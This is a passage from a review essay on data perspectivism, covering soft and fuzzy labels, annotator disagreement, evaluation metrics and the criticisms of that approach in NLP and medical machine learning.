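The largest gain, from 61% to 71%, is also the hardest to explain. If half the raters guess and the other half are right 95% of the time, all independently, the majority vote of 19 raters is wrong on only about 1% of objects. A forest trained on those labels should do nearly as well as one trained on perfect labels. The published alpha for all 21 raters is also −0.35, when the described procedure should give roughly 0.2. Either the simulated raters did not behave as described or the three synthetic datasets differed in some other way.

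All six tests also assume that each case has one correct label. For the tumour cells, the researchers tested only on images about which all 11 raters agreed. The results may show that recording the raters' doubts helps a model find the right answer in clear cases, but they don't show how the model handles borderline cases, where Cabitza and colleagues expect disagreement to be most useful.

### What Campagner proves about fuzzy labels

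*Learning from Fuzzy Labels* (Campagner, 2023) develops the possibility approach further. A fuzzy label gives each category a possibility between 0 and 1, and the theory assumes that the correct category never gets 0. When several raters label the same item, this means assuming that at least one of them is right.

One established way to learn from such labels is to judge each prediction optimistically. For the comment, the loss is 0 for predicting "offensive" and 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 for predicting "not offensive". Campagner proves that the success of this method depends on how often wrong categories look possible and right ones look fully possible. In the worst case no amount of data is enough, and a developer cannot detect this from the fuzzy labels alone. Even for simple linear classifiers and common loss functions, no efficient algorithm for this method exists unless P = NP, which most computer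 scientists doubt. Methods that compare an object with its nearest neighbours are fast, but the amount of data they need can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Campagner's alternative, the ensemble with randomly drawn labels, runs efficiently whenever its component models do. If the possibilities are well calibrated and the component models learn reliably, it approaches the best classifier that can be learned without the true labels.

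The ensemble had the best average accuracy of seven algorithms tested on 29 standard datasets with artificially blurred labels and five with real imprecise ones. Its lead over the runner-up, DELIN, which uses nearest neighbours and reduces the number of features, was not statistically significant. All seven algorithms learned from fuzzy labels, so the experiments don't show whether they would have beaten a majority vote. For the two datasets labelled by a panel of raters, tumour cells and knee scans, testing again used only unanimous cases.

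### Results from 2025 and 2026

A more direct comparison comes from stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text supports a claim. *Embracing Diversity* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2025) used news articles that Google and Bing returned for 57 queries on controversial topics. Three crowd workers had labelled each article as pro, against, neutral or not about the topic, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.35). The researchers shortened long articles with GPT-4 Turbo, then trained models on either majority or soft labels. They also repeated the comparison with labels from three small language models. The models trained on soft labels consistently had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and were less confident.

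Their soft labels differ from vote shares. In the worked example, two raters choose "pro" and one "neutral", and the soft label is 60% pro, 20% neutral and 10% for each of the two stances that nobody chose. These numbers match a softmax of the vote counts, a formula that turns any set of numbers into positive shares. It would turn a six-to-four vote into 88% and 12%, and even a unanimous vote of three would leave 13% for the other stances. Some of the lower confidence therefore comes from the formula. Some of the higher F1 may too, since making labels slightly less certain is known to reduce overfitting. Comparing the results with those from majority labels softened by the same amount would separate this effect from the value of the raters' disagreement.

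Models that predict individual raters' labels have a more mixed record. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measured the error for each rater. Most families of algorithms did better overall than simple averages. But on some datasets, predicting each text's average rating for everyone beat all the other algorithms, including those that used information about who gave which label.

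The models were also worse at predicting raters who often disagreed with others. An increase of one standard deviation in a rater's disagreement went with an increase of 0.025 in the normalised squared error, or 0.4 squared points on a scale from 1 to 5. The number of labels a rater had contributed made no significant difference. This is a problem for the hope that perspectivism will give a voice to people in the minority, since the models predicted their labels least accurately. The result doesn't show that the models failed to capture a coherent minority view, because careless raters also disagree with others and random answers can't be predicted. Lowmanstone and colleagues advise dataset creators who want high performance to write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would make raters easier to predict but might also remove the differences that perspectivists want to study.

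Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models in the literature share information across raters while still allowing raters to differ. They call the evidence on adding demographic information mixed. Adding it brings limited gains in some studies, and gender, race or age does not consistently explain labels in tasks such as judging word similarity. Disagreement is still hard to model with large language models. One study in the survey found that long chains of reasoning mainly help a model settle on a final answer, and do less to help it match the distribution of human labels.

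### Testing without a single correct answer

Cabitza and colleagues concede that validation becomes harder without a single ground truth. Suppose three models put the probability that the comment is offensive at 95%, 60% and 45%.

| Prediction for "offensive" | Correct by majority label | Cross-entropy against majority label | Cross-entropy against soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 0.05 | 1.23 |
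| 60% | Yes | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 45% | No | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Lower cross-entropy is better. The 95% model scores best of the three against the majority label and worst against the soft label. The 45% model gets the majority label wrong, but it is much closer to the raters' split than the 95% model. A researcher who trains on soft labels and tests on majority labels may therefore miss an improvement, while one who uses soft labels for both gives the soft-label model an advantage from the start.

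Basile argued in 2020 that datasets for subjective tasks should keep every label for testing as well as training, and illustrated this with a simulation. Ten artificial raters from two backgrounds labelled 1,000 objects. Basile varied how difficult the task was and how often the right label depended on a rater's background. When he trained and tested on majority labels, the link between difficulty and accuracy became less clear as more labels depended on background. It stayed much clearer when he trained and tested a separate classifier for each rater and averaged the ten accuracies. Some of this clarity was to be expected, because an average of ten scores fluctuates less than a single score. Basile changed the training and test labels together, so the simulation cannot isolate the effect of changing the test labels.

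Soft metrics compare the predicted distribution with the raters' distribution, so nobody has to choose a single correct label. They also reward a model for recognising that a comment is divisive. But even a perfect prediction for the six-to-four comment has a cross-entropy of 0.67, while a perfect prediction for a unanimous one has zero, so scores on different datasets are hard to compare. Subtracting the cross-entropy of a perfect prediction gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for every perfect prediction. This measure is still not symmetric. Predicting 80% when 60% of raters say "offensive" gives a divergence of 0.105, while predicting 60% when 80% do gives 0.092. Xu and Jurgens cite work showing that cross-entropy, and to a lesser extent such divergences, can obscure real differences between models.

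The target is also uncertain. If exactly 60% of a large population found the comment offensive, a random sample of ten people would split six to four only about a quarter of the time. And no formula for comparing distributions can distinguish a model that captures a minority view from one that reproduces careless answers.

Scoring a model on each rater separately shows whether it can predict who disagrees, which a soft metric cannot do. A model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most six of the ten raters on this comment, while one that distinguishes them could match all ten. Researchers have not settled on a measure for this either. Lowmanstone and colleagues list F1, the average distance from the rater's answer and several others. To show how widely the choice varies, they cite a paper from the 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition for models of disagreement.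 They chose squared error because it accounts for how far a predicted rating is from the rater's own. This suits their datasets, which they limited to ordered ratings because several of the algorithms predict a number. Individual raters also change their answers. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, so even a model that reproduced a rater's first answers exactly would often be wrong about the second.

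## How other researchers have used and criticised the paper

The paper has a following in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with software for human language. NLP researchers have met every year since 2022 at a workshop called NLPerspectives. In the preface to the first proceedings, Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues (2022), in *1st Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*, presented "strong perspectivism in NLP" as an extension of earlier efforts to document datasets, and cited the 2021 preprint. The NLPerspectives website repeats the sentence but cites the 2023 paper instead. By the third workshop, the organisers had dropped both the word "strong" and the citation from their preface. In their 2026 *Call for Papers*, they cite the 2023 paper again but describe perspectivism as "a proposed solution to deal with subjectivity". This description is narrower than the paper's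 argument, which is also applied to medical diagnosis.

The workshops show that a community has formed around the argument, but they are not independent of Basile and Cabitza. Basile helped to organise them, and Cabitza sat on the programme committee in 2022 and 2024 and is listed as the keynote speaker in the programme that NLPerspectives published for May 2026. The community is also fairly small. The third workshop received 28 submissions and accepted 22 (Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues, 2024, *3rd Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*).

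Citation counts are a poor guide to the paper's influence, because citations are split between two versions with different first authors and years. Researchers writing before 2023 could cite only the preprint, and some later ones still do. Adding the two counts would double-count any work that cites both. The preprint is also easy to confuse with *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, which Basile wrote with a largely different group, because both can be cited as "Basile et al. (2021)". In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) credit "Basile et al. (2021)" with the phrase "perspectivist turn", which is in the preprint's title, but their reference list gives the other paper.

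### A changed definition of weak perspectivism

*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey by Simona Frenda, Basile and others, appeared online in August 2024 and in print in June 2025. Frenda and colleagues credit their definitions of weak and strong perspectivism to the 2021 work, but only their definition of strong perspectivism matches the original. The survey defines weak perspectivism as only collecting and analysing separate labels, whereas the 2021 definition also included combining them into one. Basile co-wrote all three texts, so the change did not come from an outsider misreading the earlier work.

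The two sets of definitions classify some projects differently.

| Project | By the 2023 paper | By the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers ten labels per comment and keeps only the majority label | Weak | Arguably not perspectivist, since no separate labels remain |
| Publishes and analyses all ten labels but trains no model | Fits neither form well | Weak |
| Trains on all ten labels to raise accuracy, then tests on majority labels | Strong | Strong by definition, but outside the survey's scope |

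The last row depends on the researchers' purpose. Frenda and colleagues left out studies that use disagreement mainly to improve a classifier, because they wanted work that tries to model people's points of view. Someone who compares studies should therefore check whether the separate labels still exist and in which steps the researchers used them, rather than rely on the words "weak" and "strong", because a claim that "weak perspectivism works" could refer to a better majority vote or to a dataset with no majority vote.

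For *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, by Frenda and colleagues, 11 reviewers assessed 40 publications and kept 37. They asked how subjective each task was, how central perspectivism was to the work, how new the work was and how widely others could apply it. Most of the studies concerned highly subjective tasks, such as detecting offensive language, emotion and sentiment, but some dealt with tasks that researchers usually consider objective, such as deciding which sense a word has in a sentence. Frenda and colleagues conclude that valid differences of view are widespread across language tasks.

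They also found that most of the included works had a perspectivist goal, even where the researchers did not use the term. This was likely given how they collected the works, which came from two shared tasks, the first workshop, and replies to the Perspectivist Data Manifesto. The manifesto asked readers to send in datasets and papers and to promote perspectivist methods. The survey describes the movement well, but it can't show how common perspectivism is in NLP as a whole.

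### Variation instead of disagreement

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed a rival term, "human label variation", for differences between labels that are all plausible, whether they come from ambiguity, a rater's uncertainty, real disagreement or a question with several right answers. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the conflicting views cannot all hold. For example, one rater might take "I'm just mad at my agent" as a yes to the question "Everything ok?" and another might take it as a no, and neither would be mistaken. The term excludes errors such as slips of attention.

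Human label variation is something researchers find in data, and perspectivism is a policy for handling it. A developer could accept that both readings of the reply are plausible and still train on the majority label, though Plank advises against this. Plank cites the preprint and treats data perspectivism as one strand of a fragmented field, in which groups working on subjectivity, inference between sentences, and language and vision together hardly overlap.

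Plank considers it an open question whether different methods suit different tasks. There is some reason to think they do. Plank cites a study in which training only on items with high agreement could make models worse, whereas Akhtar, Basile and Patti improved a hate-speech model by removing the most polarised messages.

The meaning of Plank's term has also widened. In their glossary, Frenda and colleagues define label variation to include noise from inattention or poor task design. Under this definition, a dataset can have a lot of label variation without any of it being worth keeping.

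### Why raters differ and whose judgment counts

Fleisig and colleagues welcome the perspectivist turn but doubt some of its assumptions. Researchers often try to explain disagreement by raters' demographic traits, which account for only part of it. In one study of hate speech, gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not predict disagreement well when each was modelled alone. In another, race was an important predictor but gender and education were not, while raters' use of social media and their opinions on whether toxic content is a problem greatly improved predictions. Language can also affect labels. Image labellers in Venezuela made apparent errors because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations.

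This objection applies mainly to researchers who model raters by demographic group. Cabitza and colleagues list a much broader range of causes of disagreement, but their advice to recruit raters of varied origin, culture and skill could still miss the differences that matter. A panel balanced on all three might include nobody who thinks toxic comments are a trivial problem.

Fleisig and colleagues also ask whose perspectives should decide what is correct, and whether all perspectives should count equally. A developer who keeps every label still has to answer these questions. Suppose six of ten raters call a comment offensive, and two of the four who disagree belong to the group it mentions. If each rater gets one vote, the soft label is 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive". If the developer gives those two raters three votes each, the count becomes six to eight, and the soft label changes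 to 43% "offensive" and 57% "not offensive".

Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of options from "democratic" to "expert-driven", and they count lived experience as expertise. They argue that only people with medical training should label medical data, but that all members of a community should have a say in its norms. They want developers to choose openly among these options. Weak perspectivism, which ideally weighs everyone's judgment equally, starts at the democratic end.

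A defender of strong perspectivism could reply that anyone who has the separate labels can change the weights later, which is impossible once only the majority label survives. This is a good reply for someone who publishes a dataset, but it helps less with a moderation system, which must either remove the comment or leave it up. New weights also can't make up for people who never took part. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, are disproportionately white and young. They raise this as a problem for majority labels, but it also affects soft labels from the same workers.

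They also worry about careless raters, and expect perspectivism to be used little unless researchers can remove spam without removing dissent. Their suggestions include adding items on which no reasonable person could disagree, and checking whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again, as Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli did in their emotion study.

### Asking for opinions and enforcing rules

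Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguished descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own view, from prescriptive labelling, in which they follow a rule. This distinction limits where perspectivism applies. Muscato (2025), in *Towards Multi-Perspective NLP Systems*, illustrates it with hate speech. A researcher may want to know what different people find hateful, while an engineer at a social media company may need labels that follow the platform's policy.

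Frenda and colleagues clearly class perspectivism as a descriptive approach. If they are right, it doesn't suit tasks in which raters apply a written policy. In those tasks, a dissenting label usually means that someone misapplied the policy or that its wording is unclear. It makes more sense to correct the label or rewrite the policy, because a model that learned the disagreement would reproduce the confusion.

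Raters can label the same object differently when asked about its features than when asked whether it breaks a rule. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some raters judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Raters were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that constituted one. A developer who used the factual labels to enforce the dress code would therefore penalise more people than the raters would have.

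Many tasks mix the two approaches. A developer may accept both "painting" and "bird" as labels for a painting of a bird but reject "cat". Fleisig and colleagues ask developers to state the limits of acceptable labels in advance. This is hardest for categories like hate speech, where people disagree about those limits.

Cabitza and colleagues could reply that separate labels are also useful when there is a rule to follow, since a narrow vote can mark a case for a second look, as they found with knee scans. That justifies keeping the labels as a check on the data, but it doesn't make a split vote the correct label. The distinction between recording opinions and applying a standard also helps where the preprint's intersubjectivity spectrum does not, because a developer usually knows which of the two the labels are meant to do, even if agreement is equally low in both cases.

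### Working conditions and truth

In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, presented at the 2024 workshop, Valette (2024) made a more hostile criticism. Valette compares labelling projects to a production line, in which a project manager designs the process, a curator trains and checks the raters, and the raters follow instructions, often without seeing the whole dataset. The work is repetitive, solitary and poorly paid. The supporters of the Perspectivist Data Manifesto object to the loss of raters' opinions, but they mention pay only in a footnote. Valette argues that the real ethical problem is how employers organise the work, and that perspectivism doesn't change this.

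The charge is largely fair. Cabitza and colleagues ask developers to report what raters earned and the conditions they worked under, which might expose bad practice but doesn't oblige anyone to end it. Their call for more raters could also add to one of the harms Valette mentions, exposure to hateful material. If twelve raters label each message instead of three, four times as many people have to read each hateful one.

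Valette also argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. A label given in good faith records how a rater understood a text, which is a fact about the rater. If sincerity is what counts, it may matter whether the rater was tired, hungry or worried, perhaps as much as the differences in culture and skill that Cabitza and colleagues recommend. This objection is strong against Aroyo and Welty, who offered a "new theory of truth", but weaker against the 2023 paper, because Cabitza and colleagues do not deny that some questions have correct answers. Tiredness is arguably also a reason to keep separate labels with names and times attached, because researchers can then check whether raters' answers change late in a shift, which they cannot do with only a majority label.

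Valette would rather researchers build collections of texts carefully, analyse them with statistical tools and rely more on information that already comes with the texts, such as the rating attached to a review. The reviewer chooses that rating, so no annotator has to guess the reviewer's opinion. But comments don't come with a record of who finds them offensive, so researchers still have to ask readers.

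### Two texts from 2026

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that every ground truth is a human construction. When discussing crowds, they cite the 2023 paper for the point that a majority vote hides real complexity. They then extend the argument to measurements, expert labels and synthetic data. In a catalogue of Martian craters, for instance, researchers counted a crater as "fresh" only if they had images from before and after the impact, so they probably missed some recent ones. The creators of a widely used mushroom dataset put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class without recording which ones.

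The mushroom case shows a limit of strong perspectivism. If ten raters can choose only "edible" or "poisonous", keeping all their labels will not recover the missing "unknown". Högberg and colleagues therefore recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing how models score on each. In one project, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types was 74% accurate, and a new model with five broader types reached 92%. Merging types should raise accuracy somewhat, because confusing two merged types no longer counts as an error. Which version is better depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to know.

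Högberg and colleagues contrast human construction with "objective truth", but their examples don't require that contrast, because a dataset can depend on many human choices while each object in it still has a correct label. People decided how to sort the mushrooms, for example, but their decisions didn't affect which ones were poisonous.

Cabitza returned to the subject in a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, with three new co-authors, including Jurman. They describe unreliable ground truths as perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning, and cite the 2023 paper in support of modelling uncertainty explicitly. They are more cautious about labels than that paper, however. They recommend using several expert raters "with appropriate aggregation schemes", which is close to weak perspectivism. They also recommend using post-mortem diagnoses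 where these exist, which presupposes that the patient had a condition the doctors could get right or wrong. They list soft labels and models of disagreement as topics for further research. The editorial is also broader than the 2023 paper, covering decision thresholds, testing at other hospitals and monitoring after release.

### Plural values in language models

Some researchers connect perspectivism with efforts to make language models accommodate a wide range of human values. Muscato does so explicitly and cites the 2023 paper as part of a wider change in how researchers design models. The link rests on the idea that a model's behaviour depends on whose judgments its developers used. Högberg and colleagues mention a well-known case in which researchers aligned a version of GPT-3 using the preferences of 40 contractors, and warned that this group did not represent everyone the model would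 affect. Muscato's experiments so far concern narrower tasks, such as detecting a text's stance on a controversial topic, so they don't show that perspectivist training makes a general assistant more pluralistic.

A model that writes free text may be able to avoid some conflicts that a classifier cannot. Fleisig and colleagues imagine one rater who prefers answers that do not discriminate and another who prefers concise ones. The two may rank a pair of answers differently, but a concise answer that doesn't discriminate would satisfy both. When two people disagree about whether a comment should stay online, a classifier has no label that would satisfy both.
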